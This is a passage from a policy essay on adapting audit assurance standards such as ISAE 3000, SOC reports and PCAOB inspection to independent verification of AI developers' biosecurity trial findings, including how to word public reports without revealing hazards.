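The verifier reads all the tasks, re-marks all 100 attempts, matches the times to the logs and finds no material error. The developer keeps the tasks and records from the public, as the criteria allow, and the verifier gives an unmodified, or clean, opinion.

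The verifier gives a **qualified** conclusion if the success rates are correct but the median time was four hours and the developer will not change its figure. Legislators might care about the speed, so the error is material. It does not affect the success rates, which are the main part of the statement, so the verifier accepts the statement "except for the effects" of the error. If the developer had instead lost the time logs, the verifier would write "except for the possible effects".

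**Adverse.** The verifier's biologists find that the graders wrongly failed five novices who used the model. The true count is 20 successes out of 50, so the difference is 20 points. The developer refuses to change its 10-point figure, and the verifier concludes that the statement is not fairly stated. If the developer had corrected the figure to 20, the verifier could have given a clean conclusion. An adverse conclusion therefore partly reflects the developer's refusal to make a correction, and readers who see a clean conclusion still need to look at the number.

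**Disclaimer.** The developer withholds the records of the 35 novices in the model group whom it counted as failures, because some contain hazardous answers. The verifier confirms the 15 successes and all the results for the internet group. But any of the 35 might have succeeded, so the difference between the groups could be from 10 to 80 percentage points. The verifier has no other way to check the 35 results, so it disclaims a conclusion.

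In that last case, the developer might ask the verifier to state that the internet group's results were correct. The PCAOB bars auditors who disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole from giving favourable opinions on selected items, because those opinions tend to overshadow the disclaimer. ISAE 3000 allows separate conclusions on separate parts of a statement, but a verifier should not start offering them once it can no longer reach a conclusion on the main figure.

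### What a modified conclusion gives away

A verifier that modifies its conclusion must include a section explaining why (69). ISA 705 requires more detail in financial audits: the size of an error where practicable, how a written disclosure is wrong, or why the auditor could not get evidence. For an AI biosecurity finding, this section is probably the most hazardous part of the report. If the verifier wrote that the graders had underrated the model's advice on a particular laboratory step, an attacker would know to use the model for that step.

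The report can reveal the same thing by comparison. If the developer publishes a result for each of five named tasks, and the verifier accepts four but says the fifth understates the model's help, readers learn which task to look at. Publishing a single pooled result avoids this but gives legislators less information.

Auditors of company accounts can leave harmful details out of their reports in limited cases. Their reports describe "key audit matters", the most significant matters in the audit. According to the Indian version of the standard, as reproduced by TaxGuru, an auditor may leave one out if a law forbids disclosure or, in "extremely rare circumstances", if the harm would reasonably be expected to outweigh the public benefit. This exception would not let an auditor leave out the reason for a modified opinion. That reason belongs in a separate section of the report so that it gets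 enough prominence, as AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* explains in the Australian version.

A missing report also gives people information if they were expecting one. Suppose 30% of statements have a problem and the verifier publishes only its clean conclusions. Ordinary delays hold up a tenth of the clean reports. When a deadline passes without a report, the chance of a problem is 30 out of 37, or about 81%. Legislators would be right to suspect a problem, but they would not know whether the figure was wrong or the evidence was missing.

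The parties should announce every engagement at the start, and the verifier should have to publish one of the four grades by a fixed date. If the engagement were kept secret until the report was ready, nobody would notice a missing report, but the developer could abandon any engagement that was going badly, and the public would see only the good results. An attacker would learn very little from the grade alone. For example, someone who learns that the verifier could not reach a conclusion still does not know what the model can do or which task it helps with.

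### When a general reason is enough

A general reason is enough if users can tell which published claim to doubt, in which direction it may be wrong and roughly by how much. For the adverse case, the verifier could write that the graders wrongly failed five novices who used the model and that the correct difference is 20 points. For the disclaimer, the verifier could write that the developer withheld the records of 35 novices it counted as failures. Neither sentence identifies a task or a step. "We cannot explain our exception for security reasons" would not be enough, because readers could not tell a trivial error from one that reverses the result.

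The verifier can give the details to people with clearance. GAO's *Reporting Privileged and Confidential Information*, from the 2003 edition of the US government's auditing standards, allowed auditors to issue a separate report, for limited official use, containing information that the law barred from general disclosure. The public report still had to state what kind of information was omitted and which requirement made the omission necessary.

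Even the size of an error may be too sensitive to publish. If the verifier knows that the statement is wrong, it should still give an adverse conclusion, publish as much of the reason as it safely can and send the rest to the restricted readers. It is doubtful whether such a report would fully comply with ISAE 3000. A disclaimer would be worse, because it would falsely suggest that the verifier did not know whether the statement was wrong. Withdrawing quietly would leave the developer's false statement unchallenged.

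When the verifier lacks evidence and the possible effects are pervasive, it has to choose between disclaiming a conclusion and withdrawing. Under ISA 705, an auditor should withdraw if the client restricted access to the evidence and withdrawal is practicable and legal. An auditor that has nearly finished may instead complete what it can, disclaim, explain the restriction and then withdraw. Disclaiming before withdrawing suits a biosecurity finding better, because the public learns that a verifier examined the finding and could not reach a conclusion. A verifier could protect this option by having the engagement terms guarantee its right to publish a disclaimer.

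Withdrawal makes more sense if the engagement should never have started. If the verifier discovers halfway through that the tasks were too hard for any novice to pass, the criteria are unsuitable, and under paragraph 43 it must consider withdrawing or else modify its conclusion. It should also consider whether to tell others what it found, including any signs of fraud or bias (paragraphs 78 and A192).

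### Claude Opus 4 and "cannot rule out"

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the stronger protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) shows the difference between being unable to reach a conclusion and finding a danger. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections but "could not rule out the need", so it applied them as a precaution. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, added that Anthropic might remove them if further testing showed that the model fell below the threshold.

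The Opus 4 system card distinguishes tests meant to show that a model is below a threshold ("rule-out") from harder tests meant to show that it has crossed one ("rule-in"). Opus 4's results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the capability and scores above 80% as evidence for it. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. Outside experts found substantially more risk in some parts of weapon acquisition, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

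In the trial in which people drafted weapon plans, the average scores were 63% and 25%. Their ratio of 2.53 was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, but each score had a margin of 13 points. At the extremes of those margins, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) or as high as 6.3 (76 ÷ 12). The higher figure exceeds the ratio of 5 that Anthropic thought would create significant additional risk. Anthropic judged the result too close to its limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

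If Anthropic had stated that Opus 4 was below the threshold, a verifier with this evidence might well have disclaimed a conclusion. It would have had no basis for an adverse conclusion, which requires evidence that the model was above the threshold. But the verifier could have given a clean opinion on Anthropic's actual statement that its tests did not settle the question. The comparison with auditing is not exact, because Anthropic was judging its own model and had all its own records. Better access would not have solved the problem, because the tests were inconclusive.

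Epoch AI, an outside organization, reached a similar view. It found that existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but it thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified because the tests could not rule out the risk either. It would have been wrong to report that Anthropic had found Opus 4 either dangerous or safe.

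Anthropic withheld details of the threats it had studied, giving only the general reason that publishing them might make attempted misuse more likely. It also left some thresholds and results out of the system card, but says it shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. Public readers could see that the evidence was inconclusive, but not whether the withheld results made danger seem more or less likely.

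Under the policy at the time, Anthropic had to apply the stronger protections unless it had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, so an inconclusive result meant that the protections applied. A disclaimer has no such consequence by itself, so legislators who commission a verifier would need to decide beforehand what happens if it cannot reach a conclusion. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version of Anthropic's policy has since replaced the safety levels with a requirement for analysis and arguments that make a strong case for safety, which leaves the company more room to decide what to do about an inconclusive result.

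## Writing a public report that does not reveal the hazard

The verifier has to report its conclusion, including to people who are not allowed to see the evidence. Suppose it addresses its full report to a legislative committee whose members and scientific advisers are allowed to read the developer's tasks. Everyone else gets a public version without the hazardous details. The verifier has to word that version so that it lets readers judge the conclusion without helping an attacker.

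### The required contents

Paragraph 69 of ISAE 3000 lists fifteen elements of an assurance report, lettered (a) to (o). The table sorts them for the developer's statement about its trial.

| Required element | Public version | What only the restricted version contains |
|---|---|---|
| Title, addressee, signature, date and place (a, b, m, n, o) | Publish | Nothing |
| Level of assurance and the statement examined (c) | Publish | Results for each task |
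| Criteria (d) | Generalise: the definition of a novice, the time limit, the number of tasks | The tasks and the marking rubric |
| Inherent limitations (e) | Publish: small groups, one model version, one date | Weaknesses of particular tasks |
| Warning that the criteria serve a specific purpose (f) | Publish | Nothing |
| Who is responsible for what (g) | Publish | Nothing |
| Assurance standard, quality rules and ethical rules (h, i, j) | Publish | Nothing |
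| Summary of the work (k) | Generalise: kinds and amounts of work | Which tasks and records the verifier examined, and why |
| Conclusion (l) | Publish in the same words | Nothing |
| Reasons for any modified conclusion (part of l) | Generalise | The full reasons |

Most elements on the list are harmless, but some of these still need care. If the conclusion refers to the developer's statement, the intended users must be able to read that statement. If the statement includes results for individual tasks, the verifier cannot prevent their disclosure by editing its own report, so the developer and verifier should agree on publishable wording before the work starts. The verifier can sign in its firm's name (A183 in the 2013 numbering) to avoid identifying people who have seen the tasks. Because the developer wrote its own criteria, the verifier may also need to explain why it considers them suitable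 (A164).

A verifier may cite ISAE 3000 only if its report contains every required element, even when a law prescribes the report's layout (71). A verifier that omits an element cannot get around this with a looser phrase such as "by reference to ISAE 3000", which the IAASB warns may mislead readers (A170). Legislators who design a form for withheld findings should therefore keep all fifteen elements and allow shorter entries for the hazardous ones.

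### Why the lower level needs the longer summary

A limited assurance report ordinarily describes the work performed in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does (A175). Without that detail, readers cannot tell how much work supports the statement that "nothing has come to our attention". The weaker conclusion therefore calls for more disclosure, which is awkward when describing the work could reveal the hazard.

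The usual approach to limited assurance makes a public report more likely to reveal the hazard, because the verifier concentrates on areas where errors are likely. Suppose the verifier suspects that the graders undervalued the model's help on the fourth of five tasks, and re-marks only that task. A candid summary of this work would direct an attacker to the task where the model may help more than the published results suggest. Re-marking all five tasks would avoid giving this clue, because the selection would not depend on the verifier's suspicions.

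When the IAASB consulted in 2011 on including a summary of the work performed, a significant majority of respondents supported requiring one for both limited and reasonable assurance, according to its *Basis for Conclusions* (2013). Opponents feared that a longer list of procedures would make limited assurance look like reasonable assurance. The board kept the requirement and relied on a compulsory statement that the work in a limited assurance engagement is less extensive and the assurance "substantially lower".

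The opponents' worry applies more strongly when the finding is withheld. A reasonable assurance report might need two sentences to explain that the verifier re-marked every attempt, while a limited assurance report might need a page to describe what the verifier did. Experiments could test whether readers notice the compulsory statement.

Other respondents wanted labels such as "positive assurance" and "negative assurance". The IAASB replied that a summary of the procedures would mean more to users than a general label. This argument is persuasive only if the verifier can publish a useful summary. If security rules reduce the summary to "we performed certain procedures", readers learn little more from the limited conclusion than they would from a label.

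Reasonable assurance does not fully remove the difficulty. No specific assurance standard describes how to check an AI biology trial, and without one the summary might need more detail, whether the assurance is reasonable or limited (A174).

### Describing the work without the content

Under the guidance, the verifier should describe the nature, timing and extent of its procedures. It can usually do this safely, without describing the tasks. For example, it could write that two biologists re-marked a random 30 of the 100 attempts and agreed with every original mark.

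Such numbers let readers work out how likely the verifier was to miss errors, even if they know no biology. Suppose the verifier also discloses that it treats an error of more than 3 percentage points in the difference between the groups as material. One wrong mark changes the difference by 2 points, so two wrong marks that push it in the same direction would be a material error. A random sample of 30 would miss both 49% of the time. If there were five wrong marks, it would miss all five 16% of the time. Readers could not work this out from "we examined a selection of records", and the IAASB warns against summaries so brief that they are ambiguous (A177).

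Drawing the sample at random also prevents the summary from revealing what the verifier suspects. If the verifier also checks suspicious records, it can publish how many it checked without identifying the task.

Numbers are much less informative about the quality of judgement. Readers might learn that two biologists spent 40 hours deciding whether the tasks resembled the work an attacker would struggle with, but not whether the biologists decided well.

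The verifier can also list what it did not do, and the guidance suggests naming some procedures that reasonable assurance would ordinarily have included. In 2011, some respondents wanted the report to detail the procedures that reasonable assurance would have involved. The board answered that a complete list may be impossible, because a verifier that has not carried out a full risk assessment does not know everything reasonable assurance would have required. A procedure's absence from the list therefore does not necessarily mean that the verifier carried it out.

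For a finished trial, a list of what the verifier did not test is mostly harmless. "We did not test whether the graders could tell the groups apart" exposes a weakness in the evidence but does not help anyone make a weapon. A similar list for safeguards now in use could be dangerous. If the verifier disclosed that it had not tested the filters on one product, an attacker would know which product to try first. That detail belongs in the restricted version of the report, at least until someone has tested those filters.

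A further safeguard is to give the full summary to a named body, such as the committee's scientific advisers, and ask it to confirm the public one. The advisers should confirm that the numbers match, that each omission is necessary to avoid a hazard, and that no omitted detail would substantially reduce a reader's confidence in the conclusion. Confirming only that the two versions are consistent is not enough, because that could be true even if the public version left out every awkward detail. The advisers should also be free to announce that they cannot confirm the public summary. This check only compares two documents, so the advisers would need the verifier's working papers to judge the verifier's work.

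Together, these measures probably resolve the conflict for work such as re-marking and comparing records. They help less with judging whether the tasks were relevant, because the reasons for that judgement may be hazardous to publish. If the verifier cannot publish a useful summary of its limited assurance work, it should either do enough work for reasonable assurance or give the limited assurance report only to a restricted group of readers.

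### Short reports, long reports and restricted use

The IAASB lets verifiers choose between short-form and long-form reports (A160). A short-form report usually contains only the required elements. A long-form report may add the terms of the engagement, detailed criteria, findings on particular aspects, the team's qualifications, the materiality level and sometimes recommendations. The verifier must keep these additions separate from its conclusion and make clear that they do not detract from it (68).

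The public report should add the materiality level and the biologists' qualifications to the short form. These details are optional, but they help readers and are safe to publish. Any mention of the biologists must not imply that their involvement reduces the verifier's responsibility for the conclusion (70). Readers are more likely to misunderstand this when the report is short, and so has less room for context, or when it names an expert (A187).

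When criteria are designed for a specific purpose, the verifier must warn readers that the result may not suit another purpose (A166), and may restrict the report to specific users (A167). According to CPA Academy, which trains accountants, American examination reports should carry an alert if only specified parties can see the criteria. A report based on the developer's withheld tasks would need that alert.

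### SOC 2 and SOC 3 as a working pair

Companies that run computer systems for others already use both restricted and public reports on the same subject. Under the AICPA's System and Organization Controls (SOC) scheme, an accountant examines a company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality. A SOC 2 report describes those controls in detail for specified readers. AICPA's *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2023) explains that a SOC 3 report covers the same matters in less detail and can be distributed freely. The cloud provider AWS issued both reports for the year to September 2025.

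According to *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*, by the accounting firm Withum, an auditor cannot produce a public SOC 3 report without first taking the steps needed for a SOC 2 examination. A verifier of biosecurity findings should likewise complete the restricted report first, then cut it down for the public without changing the conclusion.

A SOC 3 report still identifies what the auditor examined. In 2019, for example, AWS attached to its report a description of the system's boundaries and its main commitments to customers. The public version leaves out much of the detail about the controls, the auditor's tests and their results, according to Scytale, which sells compliance software. Suppose an auditor checked 25 employees who had left a company and found that two had kept their access too long, but still gave a clean opinion. Readers of the detailed results could decide that the two failures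 mattered, but the public version might show only the clean opinion.

The public version of a biology report should therefore be more detailed than a SOC 3 report. If the biologists disagreed with two marks but the errors cancelled out, the verifier can safely publish this, and readers would learn something about how good the marking was.

Another difference is that the AICPA publishes the criteria for SOC reports, so readers of a SOC 3 report can look them up, while the biology tasks remain secret. Prospective customers who need more detail can sometimes get the SOC 2 report, perhaps under a nondisclosure agreement, according to the audit firm Schellman. The public has no comparable way to see the biology tasks, so the public version gives them an explanation rather than assurance.

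Restricting the use of a report does not keep it secret. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the audit firm Insight Assurance gave a clean opinion on the security controls of the platform METR uses to evaluate AI models. The report is "intended solely" for METR's management, its partners, regulators with enough knowledge to understand it, and certain others. But the whole report is on METR's website, including a list of the software METR uses. The first page of a SOC 2 report from the software company OneTrust (2025) prohibits unauthorised distribution, but it is also on the company's website.

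Neither case is necessarily a security failure, because restrictions on SOC 2 reports are largely meant to stop people from relying on a report they do not understand. But a restricted biology report has to keep hazardous information from attackers, so it needs a list of approved readers, controlled copies and a secure place to read them, as well as a notice on the first page.

### Badges and one-word verdicts

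Under ISAE 3000, a verifier does not report orally or with a symbol unless a written report is also readily available (A158). The IAASB suggests linking the symbol to the report online. If the developer's launch page carries an "independently verified" badge, readers should be able to click it to see the level of assurance, the exact statement and the work done. They can't do this if the only written report is restricted, so in that case the verifier should not allow a public badge or tell a public hearing that the 10-point figure "checked out".

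A badge reading only "SOC 2" could refer to either a Type 1 or a Type 2 report. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period. METR's report is Type 1 and covers its controls as of 1 August 2025. The auditor's opinion on whether those controls would meet METR's commitments is conditional on the controls having operated effectively.

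A badge may also suggest assurance on the wrong subject. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* states that an independent auditor has evaluated its products for a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The portal covers matters such as security and privacy in its ChatGPT services, but a hurried reader could think the auditor had checked whether the models help people make weapons.

Companies have a commercial reason to use badges. *SOC 3 Reports*, a sales page from the accounting firm PBMares, recommends using the report and the AICPA logo as a "seal of quality" in marketing. A logo also does not show whether the auditor did the work properly. The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

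The rule on symbols applies to the verifier, not the developer, so the engagement terms should bar the developer from using a badge, or a word such as "verified", without a link to the public version.

### A specimen reasonable assurance report

The IAASB decided not to include model reports in ISAE 3000 because, according to its staff, a generic model would be of little value for the varied subjects it covers and might discourage other styles, particularly long reports. The IAASB does publish model reports for sustainability, a narrower subject. In its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), the model reports for limited assurance include a summary of the work performed.

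The left column below, read from top to bottom, is a short public version of a reasonable assurance report on the developer's trial.

| Wording | What it commits the verifier to |
|---|---|
| "Independent reasonable assurance report to the Science Committee: public version." | The verifier is independent and did enough work for the higher level. The committee is the intended user and has a fuller report. |
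| "The developer states that in March 2026, 15 of 50 novices (30%) succeeded at its laboratory tasks with version 2.1 of its model, with refusals removed, and 10 of 50 (20%) with internet search without AI." | The verifier checked these counts, this version and this date. It makes no commitment about other versions or more skilled users. |
| "The developer is responsible for the trial and the statement. We are solely responsible for our conclusion, although biologists assisted us." | The verifier cannot blame the biologists if the conclusion is wrong. |
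| "The developer designed the tasks and marking rules for this trial, and they may not suit other purposes. We consider them suitable for measuring novices' success at this kind of laboratory work." | The verifier assessed the criteria and did not simply accept the developer's choice. |
| "The Committee may inspect the tasks. We omit them here because they could help someone cause harm." | The verifier agrees that the hazard justifies the omission. |
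| "Because the groups were small, the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point fall to a 27-point rise." | The verifier is not presenting 10 points as an upper limit. |
| "We treated an error of more than 3 percentage points in the difference as material." | The verifier could clear a statement with one wrong mark, but not with two that push the difference in the same direction. |
| "We re-marked all 100 attempts, compared them with the enrolment list and system logs, and tested the controls over marking." | The verifier has records that would let an experienced outsider understand this work. |
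| "We followed ISAE 3000 (Revised). Our firm applies ISQM 1 and the IESBA Code." | The verifier met the whole assurance standard, and its firm follows international rules on quality management and ethics. |
| "In our opinion," | The verifier has made a positive judgement and reduced the risk of error to an acceptably low level. It does not guarantee the result. |
| "the developer's statement is fairly stated," | The verifier accepts the statement about the trial, which is not a statement that the model is safe. |
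| "in all material respects." | Errors too small to change users' decisions may remain. |
| Signature, date and city | The verifier had its evidence by that date and considered relevant events up to then. |

### A specimen limited assurance report

The limited assurance report has "limited" in its title, and its summary and conclusion differ from those of the reasonable assurance report. The two reports use the same wording for the statement, responsibilities, criteria, limitations, materiality and standards, and the same closing details.

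| Wording | What it commits the verifier to |
|---|---|
| "We interviewed the testing team, recalculated both success rates and compared the 100 records with the enrolment list." | The verifier did these things, but may have relied on the team's answers for other matters. |
| "Two biologists re-marked 30 attempts, drawn at random from all 100, and agreed with every mark." | Every attempt could have entered the sample, so the developer did not remove hazardous records first. |
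| "We did not re-mark the other 70 attempts, test the controls over marking or examine the system logs." | The verifier admits these gaps, but does not promise that the list is complete. |
| "Our procedures differed in nature and timing from those for reasonable assurance and were less extensive. Our assurance is therefore substantially lower." | The verifier includes the compulsory comparison and does not present its work as equal to the higher level. |
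| "The Committee's scientific advisers compared this summary with the full one and confirmed that it omits only hazardous details." | The verifier gave the advisers the full summary. They are responsible for the confirmation. |
| "Based on this work," | The conclusion rests on the procedures described above. |
| "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" | The verifier planned to obtain meaningful assurance and followed up any sign of a material error. It did not necessarily look everywhere. |
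| "the developer's statement is not fairly stated, in all material respects." | The verifier knows of no reason to reject the statement, but gives no positive opinion that it is right. |

### When the developer states that its model is dangerous

The limited form is especially confusing when the developer's statement is a warning. If the developer tests a later model and states that it raised novices' success by more than the company's 10-point limit, the clean limited conclusion would read, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the developer's statement that its model exceeds the limit is not fairly stated."

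The verifier has found no reason to doubt the warning. But a reader who misses the "not" near the end, or who sees a headline quoting only "nothing has come to our attention", could think that the verifier had looked for danger and found none. Someone who reads the sentence correctly could still wrongly take it as confirmation that the model is dangerous, when the verifier might have found no reason for doubt because it did little work.

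Limited assurance is otherwise easier to defend for a warning than for a reassuring statement, because wrongly accepting a warning usually does less harm. The verifier can also choose clearer words, since ISAE 3000 does not prescribe exact wording. One of the IAASB's examples of a limited conclusion uses "we are not aware of any material amendments" (A180), so the verifier could write: "The developer states that its model exceeds its 10-point limit. Based on our limited work, we are not aware of any material amendments that this statement needs."

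With reasonable assurance, the verifier could state its conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the developer's statement that its model exceeds the limit is fairly stated." If the measured effect is large, the extra work this requires may be modest, and legislators would get a warning much harder to misread.

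## Independence, inspection and correction after the report is issued

An opinion that a developer's statement is fairly stated carries more weight from an audit firm than from others because the firm must follow rules on ethics and independence, check its own work and admit outside inspectors. It can also face lawsuits, fines or the loss of its licence. A verifier of AI biosecurity findings may have few of these safeguards, and readers who cannot see the evidence cannot make up for any that are missing.

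### Who may claim to follow ISAE 3000

ISAE 3000 assumes that the people doing the work follow the IESBA Code, the international code of ethics for accountants, or rules at least as demanding, and that their firm follows the international standard on quality control or an equivalent (paragraph 3). A verifier that does not meet the requirements of ISAE 3000 may not claim to comply with it (paragraph 15).

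The verifier need not be an accountant (4), but a non-accountant must name the ethical and quality rules it applies instead (69). Those rules must cover every subject on a list from the IAASB, including financial interests, family ties, recent jobs with the client, long association with the client, other services sold to the client and the size of fees (A33 and A34). They must also address five threats: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, promoting the client's position, familiarity and intimidation.

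AI evaluators have begun to write their own rules. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of leading independent evaluation organisations, issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or a close relative directly own shares in it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

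That rule deals with one subject on the IAASB's list. An evaluator that wanted to cite ISAE 3000 would have to show that AEF-1 and its own policies together covered the other subjects, and that its quality control matched an audit firm's. Probably few could do this today. Kalkar and colleagues found that nobody yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators, and in June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts what independence and qualifications such evaluators should have (*Call for participants*, 2026). An evaluator can do careful work without citing ISAE 3000, provided it tells readers which rules it followed.

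Accounting firms already work under assurance rules but usually don't employ biologists. A firm can hire outside experts, but it must assess their competence and ask about interests that could affect their objectivity (52). The partner in charge must also understand the subject well enough to take responsibility for the conclusion (31). An accounting firm working with a biosecurity organisation may be the most practical team, as long as one of them is responsible for the report.

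### Who pays the verifier

Outside evaluations of leading AI models mostly happen when a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. As an example of paid work, Kalkar and colleagues cite Anthropic's September 2026 partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which is meant to place evaluators inside the company.

The accountants' rules do not forbid a developer from paying its evaluator, since companies normally pay their own auditors. The IESBA Code covers matters such as whether the fee depends on the result and how large it is relative to the firm's income. Because there are so few developers, one client's fee can be a large share of an evaluator's income. An evaluator with three equal clients could lose a third of its income by giving one adverse conclusion.

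Credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis show the risk of letting the assessed party choose and pay its assessor. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. An AI developer could similarly ask several verifiers how much work they consider "meaningful" for limited assurance and hire the one that plans the least.

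Donations can create ties too. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, says these donors want more accountability, which is plausible. But if AVERI ever verified a finding by one of their employers, readers would need to know about the donations.

Kalkar and colleagues would make developers pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose and pay the verifier. They would also bar verifiers from selling advice on fixing the problems they find. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. That matters for biology, where the few people qualified to judge a trial may have worked for the company that ran it.

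Legislators have so far adopted only some of these safeguards. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo yearly audits of catastrophic risk by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state designate verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The PCAOB can fine the auditors it oversees, but how often it does so depends on who runs it. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 33 completed cases against auditors in 2025, 28 before the chair left in July and five under the acting chair. Over 98% of that year's $17.6 million in penalties came from the earlier period.

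Many AI evaluators have no audit licence to lose, and a draft federal bill from June 2026 would also give licensed verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Nobody could then sue a verifier for carelessly clearing the developer's false 10-point figure.

There is a case for giving verifiers some protection from liability, because a single lawsuit over a biological attack could bankrupt any of them, and fear of being sued could keep good ones away. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors only if they followed established best practice. This seems the better rule, though a court would need access to the withheld evidence to decide whether they had.

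### What inspectors find in auditors' files

PCAOB inspectors read parts of selected audits and report how many had a "Part I.A deficiency", meaning the auditor did not have enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency. The figures for individual firms and the Big Four come from Ho and Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, and those for all firms come from the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025).

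| Firms | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 39% | Not given |

These rates don't measure how often audit opinions were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64 but no incorrect opinions. Inspectors often cannot tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's file and what the company has published. The rates also don't represent all audits, because inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits for their risk and only 12 at random. A special team picked the other four.

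The sharp fall for the Big Four may not be entirely due to better auditing. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests, admittedly as speculation, that inspectors have become more lenient; the US government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The calculation cannot separate better audits from softer inspections or a different choice of audits to inspect. Worldwide, the number of inspected audits with problems rose slightly in the 2025 survey, according to *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (Accounting Today).

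A low rate at an accounting firm is also weak evidence of how well the firm would check a biology trial. The PCAOB figures cover audits of listed companies, and no similar figures exist for AI biosecurity work.

Even together, these safeguards do not guarantee a sound opinion. For years EY gave clean opinions, at the reasonable level of assurance, on the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company. It did so under ethics rules, quality control and a national regulator. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist, and within days it filed for insolvency. In 2023 the regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Journalists had questioned Wirecard's accounts long before it collapsed. Outsiders have far less to question when a biology trial is withheld, so an inspector may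 be the only person able to catch the verifier's mistake.

### Inspecting a file that is dangerous to keep

Verifiers' working papers must let an experienced outsider follow their work (79). Verifiers ordinarily keep these papers for at least five years (A200) and may not remove anything from the file before that period ends (82). But every copy of a hazardous task could leak. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of leaking in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the developer's own copy has about a 5% chance of leaking. If the verifier and an inspector each keep another, the chance that at least one of the three leaks is about 14%.

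The verifier should therefore decide what to put in the file before closing it. Paragraph 79 calls for an understandable record, which need not include a copy of every task. The file could identify each task by number, record the biologists' marks and reasoning in general terms, and include a digital fingerprint of the original document, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. An inspector could later use the fingerprint to confirm that the developer was showing the same task. A deleted task cannot be recovered from its fingerprint, so the engagement terms should require the developer to preserve the originals. Ideally, a government vault would also hold one sealed copy.

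An inspector of such a file would also need the right to see the original evidence. PCAOB inspectors work mainly from what the auditor kept, and here the auditor would have kept little of the most important evidence.

| Who inspects, and where | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A second cleared reviewer from another organisation | Can challenge the biologists' judgements before the verifier signs | May know the first team well, since the field is small, and has no power to punish |
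| A government body | Can have legal power to demand records and penalise the verifier | May lack biologists or come under political pressure |
| Any inspector, on the developer's premises | Needs no extra copy of the tasks | Depends on the developer for access, equipment and space |

Evaluators who work on a developer's premises can still lose their independence. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, warn that this could happen if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' access, notes or records. They suggest rotating evaluators to keep them from growing too familiar with the company.

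The arrangements work best together. A second reviewer could test the main judgements before the verifier signs. Government inspectors could later examine the originals at the developer's site and keep their own notes there in a safe the developer cannot open. Kalkar and colleagues propose that inspectors choose some files at random and others because of complaints or high stakes. Biosecurity reports will be few and the stakes will be high, so inspectors could reasonably examine all of them.

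The PCAOB's way of publishing results would need to change. Its reports refer to the audited companies by letters, such as "Issuer A", so investors cannot tell whose audit lacked evidence. It also publishes criticisms of a firm's quality control only if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months. The PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms of one firm in March. Legislators should not have to rely for a year on a verifier that inspectors already know has serious flaws. An inspector of biosecurity reports could name the report and state that its evidence was insufficient without describing any task.

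### New facts and new models

Suppose that two months after the verifier gives a clean opinion, the developer's contractor discovers that six people in the internet group, four of whom succeeded, had used an AI model. Excluding those six lowers the internet group's success rate from 20% to 14% and increases the difference between the groups from 10 percentage points to 16.

The verifier must respond if it learns of facts like these, which might have changed its report had it known them at the time (61). It could investigate, ask the developer to correct the statement and issue a new report, or tell users to stop relying on the old one. But it has no duty to keep looking for such facts after the report date, so it may never learn of them. The engagement terms should require the developer to tell the verifier about them and let staff and contractors contact the verifier directly.

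If the developer releases version 2.2, the statement about version 2.1 in March 2026 remains true, but legislators may wrongly apply it to the new version. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany AI evaluations, with a space for the conditions that would make a result obsolete.

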